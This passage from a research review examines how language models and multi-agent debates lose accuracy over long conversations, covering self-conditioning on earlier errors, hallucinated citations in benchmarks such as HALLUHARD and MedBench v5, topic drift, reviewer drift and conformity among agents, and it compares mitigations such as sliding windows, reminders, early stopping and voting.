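Thinking removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whatever share of the earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were. The researchers offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right result, may have weakened the tendency to continue a pattern. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked on each new turn more independently. The researchers read the reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers.

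Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not have the same effect. Gemma 3 models still self-conditioned when the history contained artificial reasoning with planted errors. This test is harder to interpret because each planted answer needs reasoning that leads to it. Otherwise, the history contains a contradiction as well as an error. Removing the earlier reasoning made the models copy the format of their earlier replies and stop reasoning.

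Sinha and colleagues looked for a similar effect outside arithmetic by reading annotated failures from three tests of agents. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (general questions that require tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation) resembled self-conditioning. These figures are weak evidence because they rest on descriptions of agents repeating mistakes. An agent may repeat a fruitless search because it lacks a better strategy, whether or not the first failure is in its context.

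### Checking earlier answers and shortening the history

One possible remedy is to tell the model to check its previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before adding the next number. This helped Gemma 3 models early in the conversation, but the checks used so many tokens that the models ran out of context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. Checking made almost no difference to the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while doing it.

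Sinha and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B with a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the context. The shorter the window, the longer the model stayed accurate.

A short window suits this task unusually well. The next total depends only on the previous total, the new word and the dictionary, so turns before the last one can only supply bad examples. The window doesn't correct a wrong total, which still passes into the next turn. Older turns matter more in the library project. The council may have said at the start that the leaflet must not mention the architect, and a short window would discard that instruction along with the model's mistakes. Deleting only the model's own answers would preserve the instruction.

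### Irrelevant text and a count that stays wrong

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows that factors other than a history of errors can also disrupt a long task. Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, processed a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, it wrote how many records it had received so far, copied a code in capitals, added two numbers and copied a random string. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's answers stayed in the history, and software scored each part separately.

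In 20 runs on each of two machines, the model never got the count wrong. Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant prose and fake codes before every record. The count went wrong in all 20 runs on each machine, and on one machine 5,072 of 8,000 lines had the wrong count. The rate of mistakes in copying codes and adding numbers barely changed, from 0.77% without the block to 0.58% with it. A single score for each line would have hidden the fact that the block affected counting but had little effect on copying and adding.

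Adding useful text did similar damage. A list of the codes seen so far cut duplicate errors to about a quarter of their usual rate on one machine, but also made the count wrong in all 20 runs. Irrelevant codes in the same format made the count wrong about as often. Many pipelines insert search results or stored notes before the current message, so testing whether that text helps with one part of the task may miss harm to another.

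In a further experiment, Serval deliberately added 10 to the model's count after about 100 records. Some 16 to 20 records later, all 20 runs were still exactly 10 too high. Under the scoring rule for the running total, the model made no new mistakes, because it correctly added one each time. The one wrong line after about 100 correct ones persisted, but it did not make the model generally worse at counting. Sinha and colleagues measured the opposite case, in which many wrong lines led to new mistakes. Both effects matter in a pipeline, but a gate that corrects the one wrong value deals only with the persisting error.

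An exact reminder of the true count before every record returned all 20 runs to the right count within two steps. Reminders also prevented the errors caused by the irrelevant block. Over 200 records, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs with the block alone, in none with the block and reminders, and in 19 with the block and neutral text of the same length as the reminders. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that needed one, 8 returned to the right count for at least five steps, and 4 of those later went wrong again. The software supplying the reminders always had the true count, but a pipeline that had the library's true opening date would not need the model to keep track of it.

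The ledger also shows that a rising error rate is not enough to establish self-conditioning. Duplicate errors became more common after record 200, even when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind. On those steps, the rate rose from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385 on one machine, and from 2 in 2,612 to 5 in 414 on the other. These counts are small, but self-conditioning cannot explain the rise, because there were no earlier errors to condition on. Longer gaps between duplicates and a growing number of codes to remember are more likely causes. Only an experiment that changes the errors in the history, as the running-total experiment did, can separate the effect of those errors from these other causes.

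### From running totals to factual claims

Wrong answers in the history also lower accuracy outside arithmetic. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) showed models a conversation in which the models had apparently already answered a question wrongly, then asked the question again. Across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, average accuracy fell by 37% on problems about shapes and, after five wrong turns, by 36% on programming problems. The programming result covers only problems that each model had failed on its first attempt. Gemini had a limited thinking budget, so the stability of the Qwen3 thinking models may not extend to all thinking models.

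Accuracy fell further when the wrong answer was repeated more often. In three small open models, one wrong answer in the history lowered average accuracy on multiple-choice tests by 10% to 42%, and five repetitions lowered it by 24% to 62%. The models were mostly copying the planted answer. On a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, it made up 65% to 94% of the wrong choices after five repetitions in the seven models tested, compared with about a third if the models had picked among the wrong options at random.

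Nam and colleagues show that a model which has dated the library to 1921 several times is likely to do so again. This effect differs from that in the running-total experiment, where every turn brings a new word. Self-conditioning would mean that the model's mistakes about the library also make it more likely to get the town hall's date wrong.

Nam and colleagues also trained small models on conversations with planted errors. When the history contained wrong answers from the model, these models' accuracy was 43% higher than that of models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. But the training did not reliably help them correct their own mistakes over several attempts, perhaps because ignoring a planted answer is easier than solving a problem they had already failed.

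Arithmetic is useful for this research because every answer has an exact right value. Researchers can plant any share of errors and judge the results without another model. But a running total lacks two important features of factual claims. The first is that the evidence needed to check a claim may be missing. A thinking model can ignore its old totals and add up all the words again, but it cannot work out a library's opening date this way.

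Second, one false fact can make others plausible, as the date of 1921 did with the returning soldiers, so arithmetic may understate how far one false claim can spread. It may also overstate the harm to unrelated answers, because a history in which half the answers are wrong is an extreme case for a competent model. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's mistake may also persist in a database or file, where correcting the history does not remove it.

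A factual version of the experiment would plant false answers about one subject and then ask about another. For example, one model could read ten false statements about the library, and another could read ten true ones of the same length. Both would then answer questions about the town's bridge from a document in their context. If the first model made more mistakes about the bridge than the second, that would be self-conditioning. If it did worse only on further questions about the library, it would more likely be staying consistent with the earlier false statements.

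## False citations and misread requests in long conversations

False facts, such as a wrong opening date for the library, carry over from one turn of a conversation to the next, and so do misreadings of what the user wants. Suppose the council asks a model for a history of the library and mentions only in its third message that the text is for schoolchildren. By then the model has written 600 words on planning disputes, and its next version may be the same text in easier vocabulary. Checking atomic claims would not catch this mistake or topic drift.

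### Requests that arrive in pieces

Laban and Hayashi (2025) measured this second kind of mistake in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting questions from existing tests into pieces. One school mathematics problem is about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long the boy will take to get ready for a snowball fight. The opponent, the rate, the target and the melting come in later messages. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably give three hours, and must then abandon that answer.

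GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated the user. It was given all the pieces of the question, chose which one to reveal next and reworded it to fit the conversation. Whenever the model under test proposed a solution, software scored it, and the conversation ended when a solution was right or no pieces were left. The model under test could therefore make several attempts at a problem, but only one when the whole question came in a single message.

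All 15 models in the experiment, from a small open Llama model to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, still scored lower when the question came in pieces, even in conversations of two turns. The experiment covered more than 200,000 simulated conversations and six tasks, including writing Python functions and database queries.

The size of the drop is less clear, but roughly a third is a fair summary. Laban and Hayashi put the average at 39% in their abstract and 35% beside a summary chart. They also report a fall from about 90% to 65%, which is 25 percentage points, or a relative drop of 28%. Averaging each task's percentage drop gives a different result from comparing the two overall averages, which may explain part of the mismatch.

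They divide this loss into two parts. Aptitude is a model's performance in its best simulated conversations, and unreliability is the gap between its best and its worst. Aptitude fell only a little, but unreliability rose a lot. So the models could still solve the problems, but their results varied much more from one conversation to another.

Laban and Hayashi's explanation is that models write long replies, fill gaps in the request with assumptions and offer a finished solution too early. The models then rely too heavily on that solution when new details arrive. This is plausible. In the library example, nobody asked about planning disputes, but in a later round the model reads 600 words about them alongside the council's real requirements.

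The main comparison can't show that the early attempts lower the score, because the two conditions also differ in wording and length. Two further conditions come closer to isolating the cause. In one, the model receives all the pieces as a bulleted list in a single message, which keeps the new wording but removes the turns. In the other, the conversation runs as usual and the user then restates every piece in a last message. Both end with the same information in one message, so a lower score in the second would suggest that something in the history, such as the model's own attempts, is responsible.

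The researchers expect real conversations to go worse than the simulated ones, because the simulated user always supplies everything the model needs. But the simulation may also be too harsh in one way, because its user only reveals the next piece of information, whereas a real person who receives a history full of planning disputes might immediately say it isn't what they wanted. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may be too high for current models.

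### A judge that opens the cited source

The most detailed measurements of false facts in conversation come from HALLUHARD, a benchmark that Fan and colleagues published in February 2026. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Each conversation lasts three turns. In the first three subjects, every question includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

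A judge built on GPT-5-mini extracts atomic claims and their citations. For each claim, it runs up to five rounds of web search, opens the most promising pages and PDF files, and selects about 1,500 words of relevant text. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source does not exist as described or does not support it. In one example, a model cited a real paper about SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and wrote that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the questions must have answers that do not change over time.

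An error like that is easy to miss without reading the source. SAFE, an older automatic checker, reads only search-engine snippets. Fan and colleagues compared both systems with two postgraduate students on about 120 claims. The new judge agreed with the students' consensus on 97% of references and 88% of content, while SAFE agreed with it on 94% and 82%. The students agreed with each other on about 93% of each. All the claims came from ten answers about research papers, so the judge's accuracy on law and medicine is less certain.

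The judge is also strict. For legal claims, it must reject a citation if any detail is wrong, even a year or page number, so a correct statement of the law with a wrong page number counts as a hallucination. It must also reject a claim that the source supports only in part. For programming, the judge marks a whole answer as hallucinated if it contains a single nonexistent package, import or function call. The averages in this table therefore combine shares of claims with shares of whole answers.

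| Hallucination rate (%) | Legal cases | Research papers | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Web search made a large difference to research and medical questions. It didn't help GPT-5.2 with legal cases or Claude with programming.

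Web search also reduced wrong references much more than it reduced unsupported claims. On research questions, GPT-5.2's rate of wrong references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, and Claude's from 38.6% to 7.0%. But the cited source still failed to support the claim in 51.6% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 29.5% for Claude. Fan and colleagues suggest this is partly because the models could not open the PDF files that their searches found. In a pipeline, a later round that only checks that each source exists would miss most of the remaining errors.

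These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may well have lower rates on the same questions, since more capable models did better within the OpenAI and Claude families. For example, GPT-5.2 averaged 58.8% without thinking, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5.

### Why later turns had more errors

Hallucination rates rose over the three turns in law, research and medicine, but fell in programming. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models conditioning on their earlier mistakes. Their evidence is that the same wrong references often reappear, and they also cite the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues.

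The counts, which cover research questions only, are lower than that suggests. Of GPT-5's 299 wrong references in the first turn, 16 (5.4%) reappeared later. The share was lowest for DeepSeek-Reasoner, at 3.7%, and highest for GPT-5.2 without thinking, at 20.5%. Across all seven models, 137 of 1,860 wrong references reappeared, or about 7%. Thinking had no consistent effect, lowering the share to 12.5% for GPT-5.2 but raising it from 5.4% to 9.4% for GPT-5.

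The low counts suggest that copying contributes little to the rise. They are not evidence for or against self-conditioning, which concerns new errors. A model could cite ten invented papers in its first answer and ten different ones in its second.

Harder questions could also explain part of the rise. In legal conversations, the model playing the user is prompted to ask something specific about precedents, cases or principles, and specific questions often concern obscure material. In a separate test of 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models were more likely to hallucinate about real but little-known papers or artworks than about nonexistent ones, where they often declined to answer. A conversation that moves from a general rule to a minor case would therefore produce more errors even if the first answer were perfect.

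The results for programming fit this explanation. Follow-ups also became narrower there, but that made them easier. A conversation might begin with a request to build a program and end with a request to fix one function, which leaves less room for invented code. If self-conditioning occurred in these conversations, the shift to easier requests outweighed its effect.

Errors may also spread through the simulated user, who reads the model's answer and asks a question that builds on it. If the model has dated the library to 1921, the user might naturally ask what the town's newspaper wrote about the opening that year. The model must then either withdraw the date or invent a newspaper report. This is probably uncommon for invented sources, because a follow-up about one would usually cause the reference to be repeated. But a follow-up can just as easily build on a false claim about a real source,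 and the count of repeated references would not include such cases.

Fan and colleagues compare turns within unaltered conversations, where the question and the history change together. To separate their effects, an experiment would need to alter the history, as the running-total experiment did, and then ask the same third question each time. That question could not contain any false premise that the user had picked up from the original answers.

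### Claims that persist when evidence is missing

*MedBench v5*, the medical benchmark from June 2026, changes the evidence a model receives instead of its history. Its hallucination audit makes eight versions of each of 90 cases. One version gives all the evidence in order. Others leave out an important finding such as a blood test, supply it only in a later turn, or add a statement that contradicts the rest of the case. The remaining versions combine these changes.

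A judge model counted the unsupported claims at each turn, and the table shows five of the ratios calculated from these counts. Each ratio is the average of nine published results, from three models on each of three sets of cases (text, images and agent tasks). The models include Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

| Measure | All evidence in order | Evidence withheld | Evidence delayed | Withheld and delayed | Contradiction added |
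|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented numbers, as a share of all numerical claims | 10% | 11% | 11% | 13% | 9% |
| Unsupported facts, as a share of all factual claims | 13% | 14% | 13% | 15% | 11% |
| Persistence: share of hallucinations that reappear in a later turn | 16% | 30% | 27% | 33% | 18% |
| Cross-contamination: share of opportunities in which a hallucination becomes a premise for later reasoning | 12% | 18% | 15% | 18% | 6% |
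| Hallucinated items, as a share of the evidence given for the final conclusion | 8% | 8% | 7% | 9% | 6% |

Withholding or delaying evidence hardly changed how often the models made unsupported claims, but it roughly doubled the share of those claims that recurred. That share rose in all nine results under each of the three conditions with withheld or delayed evidence. For GPT-5.5 on cases with images, it rose from 5% to 33% when evidence was both withheld and delayed.

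Withholding evidence had a less consistent effect on cross-contamination, raising it from 11% to 32% for Gemini 3.5 Flash but halving it for Qwen3.7-Max. The last row barely changes, so a claim that recurs in the conversation does not necessarily end up supporting the diagnosis.

Explicit contradictions seem to have made the models more careful. They reduced cross-contamination in seven of the nine results, and persistence averaged 18% when a contradiction accompanied delayed evidence, compared with 27% for delay alone. *MedBench v5* also measures how often the model withdraws a hallucination that a contradiction has exposed, and how often a contradiction leads it to invent something new. Many published values for the first measure are exactly 0.33, 0.50 or 0.75, which suggests that they are based on only a few events. An eighth measure counts important genuine evidence that the model leaves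 out.

The increase in persistence could be partly an artefact. If delaying the evidence adds turns to a conversation, an early claim has more chances to reappear. The judge also flags claims that lack support at the time, so a doctor's reasonable guess about a test result would count as a hallucination until the result arrived. If the result never arrives, there may be nothing to correct the guess.

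The measurements are rough. Only 15 of the 90 cases include images, and there may be few hallucinations in those cases from which to calculate persistence. Human raters checked the benchmark's automatic scoring on 440 ordinary answers and found only fair agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did not check its tracking of hallucinations, which is harder. The text and the result tables also list different third models for two of the three sets. For the agent cases, the text lists Qwen3.7-Max and the tables list Grok 4.20.

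*MedBench v5* also offers some evidence on whether 2026 models still answer too early, because it measures how often a model reaches a definite conclusion before it has enough evidence. When evidence was both withheld and delayed, models did this in 4% to 6% of the text cases. On the 15 image cases, the rate rose from zero to 33% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from zero to 53% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while GPT-5.5's rate fell from 40% to 33%.

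Under the same condition, the models wrongly kept an earlier diagnosis at most 10% of the times a substantial revision was needed. Laban and Hayashi report a worse result, that models do not recover after taking a wrong turn. The two results are hard to compare because new medical evidence may directly contradict a diagnosis, whereas a new detail about melting snowballs only makes an earlier answer incomplete.

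## How open-ended discussion drifts away from the question

Topic drift is hard to notice because an open-ended question, such as whether a town should renovate or replace its library, has no single right answer to compare the discussion with. Each message is also a sensible reply to the one before, so none looks like the mistake.

Models also tend to give the latest message more weight than the question. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, noticed that in long debates the models typically attended only to the most recent answers. In their debates, several copies of a model answer a question separately. The software then shows each copy the others' answers and asks it to update its own, repeating this for a few rounds. If the copies still disagree, a vote can settle the answer.

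### Seven turns of debate on ten tasks

In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) let debates run for seven turns to see what happens when agents keep talking. Each debate had three agents, all copies of Llama-3.1-70B, with expert roles suited to the question, such as translator or statistician. In every turn, each agent wrote one message agreeing with the current solution or proposing a better one, and then the agents voted. They could read only the task, the current solution and the previous turn's messages. In 99% of debates, the agents first agreed within two turns, so most of the discussion took place after they had settled on an answer.

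Becker and colleagues use the term problem drift for a decline in performance as agents diverge from the task. To measure it, they score each turn's solution against a reference answer. If Mᵣ is the score after turn r, between 0 and 1, then

FOCUSᵣ = Mᵣ − Mᵣ₋₁

Adding up FOCUS over several turns gives the last score minus the first, because the scores in between cancel out. A negative total counts as problem drift. A debate that scores 0.9, then 0.6, then 0.9 again has drifted by the second score and recovered by the third.

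| Task | Ended better than after turn 1 | Ended worse |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing (ETPC) | 26.5% | 69.5% |
| News summaries (XSum) | 37.9% | 54.1% |
| Translation (WMT19) | 13.2% | 69.9% |
| Multistep reasoning (StrategyQA) | 3.7% | 5.8% |
| Filling in a missing word (WinoGrande) | 6.8% | 8.6% |
| Algebra (AQUA-RAT) | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.1% | 8.7% |
| Mixed exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 4.0% | 8.7% |
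| Everyday morality (ETHICS) | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 6.1% | 11.8% |

Other debates drifted but then recovered. With these included, 76% to 89% of debates drifted on the first three tasks, which ask for free text, and 7% to 21% drifted on the rest. Recovery was rare in translation, at 9% of drifting debates, and most common on ETHICS, at 45%.

GPT-5-mini, a newer OpenAI model, did much worse on MMLU-Pro in a supplementary run, with 59% of debates ending worse. However, none of its 355 debates kept a right answer through all seven turns, compared with 52% of Llama's. A fault in reading or scoring the answers seems more likely than a newer model losing every correct answer it had.

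### Whether a lower score means a change of topic

In one translation debate, the agents settled on "To make such a statement would be arrogant and condescending". A turn later they changed it to "To make such an assertion would be presumptuous and condescending". The translation's BLEU score, which is based on the runs of words it shares with a reference translation, fell from 56.6 to zero. Most readers would accept either sentence, and the agents kept discussing the translation throughout.

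The main results for free text use BERTScore, which compares words by meaning and so penalizes synonyms less. Almost any rewording still changes the score slightly, and the definition of drift sets no minimum size. As a result, 96% of paraphrasing debates ended with a different score than they started with, compared with under 10% on StrategyQA. Chance alone could produce many of these drifts. If each of the six later turns were equally likely to raise or lower the score by a random amount, 77% of debates would fall below their starting score at some point. This comparison is rough, since agents often leave a solution unchanged. But chance does not explain why translations ended worse five times as often as they ended better.

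A lower score is more meaningful on a multiple-choice question, because it shows that the agents have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. But a wrong answer can still address the question. Becker and colleagues also tried a measure closer to topic drift, which converts the messages and the task into lists of numbers representing their meaning and compares them. It had almost no correlation with FOCUS (0.024, where 1 would be perfect agreement). So problem drift measures worsening answers, and the high rates for free text do not show that discussions left their subject.

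The similarity measure has its own weaknesses. An agent may need to discuss a side issue to answer the question well, which would lower the similarity without doing any harm. Conversely, a digression on library architecture might score as highly relevant for the council.

### What went wrong in 170 debates

Eight people read excerpts from 170 drifting debates and labelled the problems, often giving an excerpt more than one label. The most common problem was a lack of progress, in 35% of excerpts, followed by low-quality feedback (26%) and a lack of clarity, which included overanalysis and insignificant changes (25%). Off-topic replies and failures to follow instructions, which shared a category, appeared in 21%. Missing or invented facts were a problem in 16%. The readers saw no problem drift in 17%.

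These labels fit a debate that has gone on too long. The agents agree, run out of things to add, and start altering a finished answer. One task was to repeat a question about who played Gandalf in *The Lord of the Rings* and then answer it. The agents got this right in the first turn. In the second, an agent in the role of "Pop Culture Enthusiast" added a detail the task hadn't asked for, that the actor had played two versions of the character. Another agent approved, and the new answer failed the test.

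Each excerpt contained only six messages, three from the turn before the score fell and three from the turn when it fell. The readers could therefore have missed a discussion that drifted slightly further from its question each turn, which is how the library discussion would probably go wrong.

### DRIFTJudge and DRIFTPolicy

A working pipeline has no reference answer, so Becker and colleagues built a detector that does not need one. DRIFTJudge, a copy of the same model, reads the question and the solutions from two consecutive turns and picks the better solution. If it picks the earlier one, it reports drift.

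On MMLU-Pro, the judge caught half of the drifts and correctly passed 92% of the turns without drift, but only 11% of its alarms were right. These figures imply that about 20 turns in 1,000 drifted. The judge caught 10 of them and raised nearly 80 false alarms. Its accuracy was 91%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have reached about 98%.

After an alarm, the software can either undo the turn and run it again or bring in a fourth agent, DRIFTPolicy. This agent has a list of the common problems and tells the others how to improve the discussion. DRIFTPolicy reduced the number of debates that drifted and did not recover by 31%, from 36 to 25 out of 373. Rerunning the turn reduced it to about 28.

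The effect on accuracy is less clear. When Llama agents voted, accuracy after seven turns was 60.1% with DRIFTPolicy and 55.7% without it. However, the runs with DRIFTPolicy were already three points ahead after the first turn, before it could have intervened. When the agents edited a shared draft instead of voting, accuracy fell over the debate by 4.1 points with DRIFTPolicy and by 2.2 points without it.

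Becker and colleagues tested two models, each with voting and, separately, with a shared draft. In all four cases, the answers were more accurate after one turn than after seven, with or without an intervention.

### A reviewer that began reviewing the conversation

Reviewing a document seems less open-ended than a debate, because the document stays the same. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested whether a second round of review helps, using 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed them in sessions with no information about how they were produced.

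F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of findings that are correct and recall R is the share of planted errors that were found. The table gives averages per document.

| What the reviewer read in the second round | Planted errors found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second round | 2.64 | 5.23 | 0.376 |
| The document and its own earlier questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 0.293 |
| The document, its questions and the author's answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 0.303 |
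| The document only, in a fresh session | 3.10 | 9.70 | 0.263 |

A second round found a few more errors but raised many more false alarms. In a pilot with ten documents, a third round lowered F1 to 0.216. Song attributes this to the reviewer inventing errors when it has run out of real ones but is still asked for findings.

The comparison puts second rounds at a disadvantage because Song counts repeated findings against precision, and two fresh reviews of the same document will naturally repeat each other. If repeats are left out, the F1 calculated from the averages is about 0.41 for one review, 0.37 with the author's answers and 0.35 for two fresh reviews. A single review still does best, but its lead is only a little more than half the published margin. Some false alarms may also be real flaws that nobody planted, although Song checked 20 borderline cases by hand and found no such flaws.

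In the pilot, reviewers that received the author's answers began to criticise them instead of the document. Song calls this Review Target Drift. In one case, three of the four new findings were criticisms of the answers. The first version of the prompt had encouraged this by including a request to check whether the answers were correct. Song replaced that request with an instruction not to criticise the exchange, but false alarms fell only from 11.4 to 10.5 per document.

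In this kind of drift, a model responds to the conversation instead of the task. This cannot be the main reason that second rounds did badly, because the reviewers in the last row had no conversation to criticise and still raised the most false alarms.

### How drift and false claims feed each other

Song's results suggest how a discussion can produce false claims if it continues after it should have ended. A false claim can also redirect a discussion. One of Becker's debates concerned the share of Chinese children aged 13 to 15 who had been in a fight at school. The agents had correctly chosen 19% when one of them cited a figure of 29% from a "China GSHS 2015 report" that does not exist. Another agent, in the role of a World Health Organization data analyst, vouched for the report, and in the next turn all three chose 29%. They had stopped estimating the figure and started discussing the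 report's credibility.

Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, studied a similar decline within single texts. They define semantic drift as a growing loss of relevance, coherence or truthfulness as a text moves away from its subject. Their measure labels each atomic claim as supported or not, then looks for the best place to split the text:

SD = max over k of ½ × (share supported before k + share unsupported after k)

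Suppose a biography contains eight claims, and only the first four and the seventh are supported. Splitting the biography after the fourth claim gives a score of ½ × (1 + 0.75), or 0.875, because all four claims before the split are supported and three of the four after it are unsupported. A score of 1 means that every supported claim comes before every unsupported one.

In 500 biographies by LLaMA2-70B, the average score was 0.78, and GPT-4 scored the same. Choosing the best split raises the score even when the order is random, so Spataru and colleagues compared the results with scores for shuffled claims. Just over 40% of the biographies showed clear drift by that test. Some contained facts about other people. A biography of the actor Matthew Perry listed him as a member of a fraternity that appears in his father's Wikipedia article.

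If the false claims come late, ending the text sooner should remove many of them. Spataru and colleagues tried several ways of doing this and some alternatives.

| Method | Claims per biography | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Let the model finish | 43.9 | 44.6% |
| Stop at the true drift point | 10.0 | 81.7% |
| Stop when ending the text is among the five likeliest next tokens | 14.5 | 58.0% |
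| Stop when new samples of the text agree less with it | 13.4 | 67.6% |
| Write five versions of each sentence and keep the most consistent | 40.2 | 53.3% |
| Let the model ask a question-answering tool | 42.3 | 43.9% |

The second row is an upper limit for early stopping, because finding the true drift point requires labels that nobody has while the model is writing. Even at that limit, the method removed 58% of the correct claims along with 92% of the false ones. The tool failed largely because the model could not handle the tool's mistakes. Newer models use tools far better, so that result is mainly of historical interest. Stopping early still has a drawback, because a shorter text leaves out true claims as well as false ones.

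### Agreeing with the other agents

Agents also drop correct answers because their peers disagree. Counting all changed answers overstates this effect, since a model may change its answer simply because it is asked again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated the two causes using five copies of GPT-4o and 1,040 exam questions on which the copies had disagreed. When the agents reconsidered alone, 37% of the answers changed. Of the remaining answers, 29% changed to a peer's answer after the agent saw the others' answers but not their reasoning.

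Those 960 switches corrected 349 wrong answers, spoiled 295 right ones, and replaced one wrong answer with another in the remaining 316 cases. Seeing the reasoning as well persuaded agents to switch in another 487 cases, but this did not reliably improve their answers, since 146 of those switches corrected a wrong answer and 166 spoiled a right one.

Agents were much more likely to be right when more of their peers were right. Hao and colleagues constructed groups of four peers with known answers. Agents were right 5.6% of the time when no peer was right, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no peer shared it. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that started in a correct majority ended with the right answer over 97% of the time. A debate adds most when the majority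 is wrong, but that is also when a lone correct agent is most likely to abandon its answer.

The size of the effect depends on the model. On a set of hard arithmetic problems in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents running Ministral abandoned a correct answer 70% of the time after reading their peers' reasoning.

Agreement can also be shallower than it looks. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, made agents commit to an answer before writing their reasons. When Qwen3.5-9B agents changed their answer, this early choice already matched the final one 65% of the time in debates, compared with 22% when agents reflected alone. So agents in debates had often adopted the new answer before writing any argument for it. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activations of agents that had given in to a majority. In three of the four models, the activations still represented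 the premise behind the agent's original answer as well as the one behind its peers' answer.

Unanimous agreement can be misleading. Batra and colleagues found that debate raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points compared with reflection.

### When debate still helps

The original case for debate was based on large gains in accuracy. Du and colleagues had three copies of the early-2023 ChatGPT model debate for two rounds. On arithmetic, debate scored 82%, compared with 67% for a single copy and 69% for a majority vote. On school mathematics, debate scored 85%, compared with 77% for a single copy and 81% for a majority vote, but with only 100 problems, the lead over voting is within the margin of error. In some debates, every copy began with a wrong answer, but they reached the right one by criticising each other's steps.

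In later comparisons, voting without debate did as well as debate or better. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, ran five copies of a small model on seven tests. With Qwen2.5-7B, voting on the first answers averaged 76.9%, while the best form of debate reached 73.8% and a single copy 72.1%. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, votes after full debate and after private reflection were both right 77.35% of the time, but the debate used 57% more tokens.

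Choi and colleagues explain this by treating an agent's belief as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball from the urn, then adds a ball of the matching colour for each answer it reads. Suppose 60% of each agent's balls initially have the right answer's colour. On average, 60% of the added balls will have that colour too, so the expected share stays at 60% however long the agents talk. A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale.

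The proof assumes that agents count answers without weighing the arguments for them, although debate is supposed to make them weigh those arguments. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this proof with a theorem by Hu and colleagues, which shows that debate can beat the first vote under other assumptions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that even in the urn model, debate helps if agents give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more likely to be correct. Asking agents how confident they are may not be enough, because Du and colleagues found that agents reported high confidence in every answer.

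Debate is most likely to help when agents start with different answers or expertise and can check each other's arguments, as they can in arithmetic. Choi and colleagues also saw a small gain on medical questions when the agents had different professional roles; debate scored 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for voting.

Voting is less useful for free text, because two leaflets about the library will never be identical. On short biographies, Du and colleagues found that debate raised accuracy from 66% to 74%, partly because the agents left out facts they disagreed on. But the score didn't count invented details outside the reference, or reference facts that a biography didn't clearly confirm or contradict. On news summaries, Choi and colleagues found almost no change over three rounds. The evidence that debate helps with a task like the leaflet is weak.

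### Comparing the filters

The simplest precaution is to restate the question in every round, which at least keeps it in the context. This isn't sufficient, because Becker's prompts repeated the full task every time and the agents still embellished the Gandalf answer. None of these studies compared debates with and without the restatement, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

A pipeline can also score each message for relevance. Comparing word meanings is fast but would probably miss the digression on library architecture. A judge model could instead check whether the message helps the council choose between renovation and replacement. DRIFTJudge was used for a different task, picking the better of two solutions, so its many false alarms do not show how well a relevance judge would work. They are still a reason to measure the relevance judge's precision before letting it delete anything.

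Stopping early has stronger support, from both Becker's debates and Song's reviews. But it can miss later improvements. Between 4% and 38% of Becker's debates improved after the first turn, depending on the task, and Du and colleagues found gains on arithmetic up to the fourth round. A reasonable compromise would be to stop once the agents agree or a turn changes only the wording, though nobody in these studies tested that rule.

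Limiting what a reviewer sees keeps it from reviewing the conversation instead of the draft. The reviewer needs the question, the draft and any instructions that still apply, such as the council's request to leave out the architect. If there is money for more reviews, Song's results support running them separately. Keeping only the findings that appeared in at least two of three separate reviews gave an F1 of 0.393, slightly above the 0.376 for one review.

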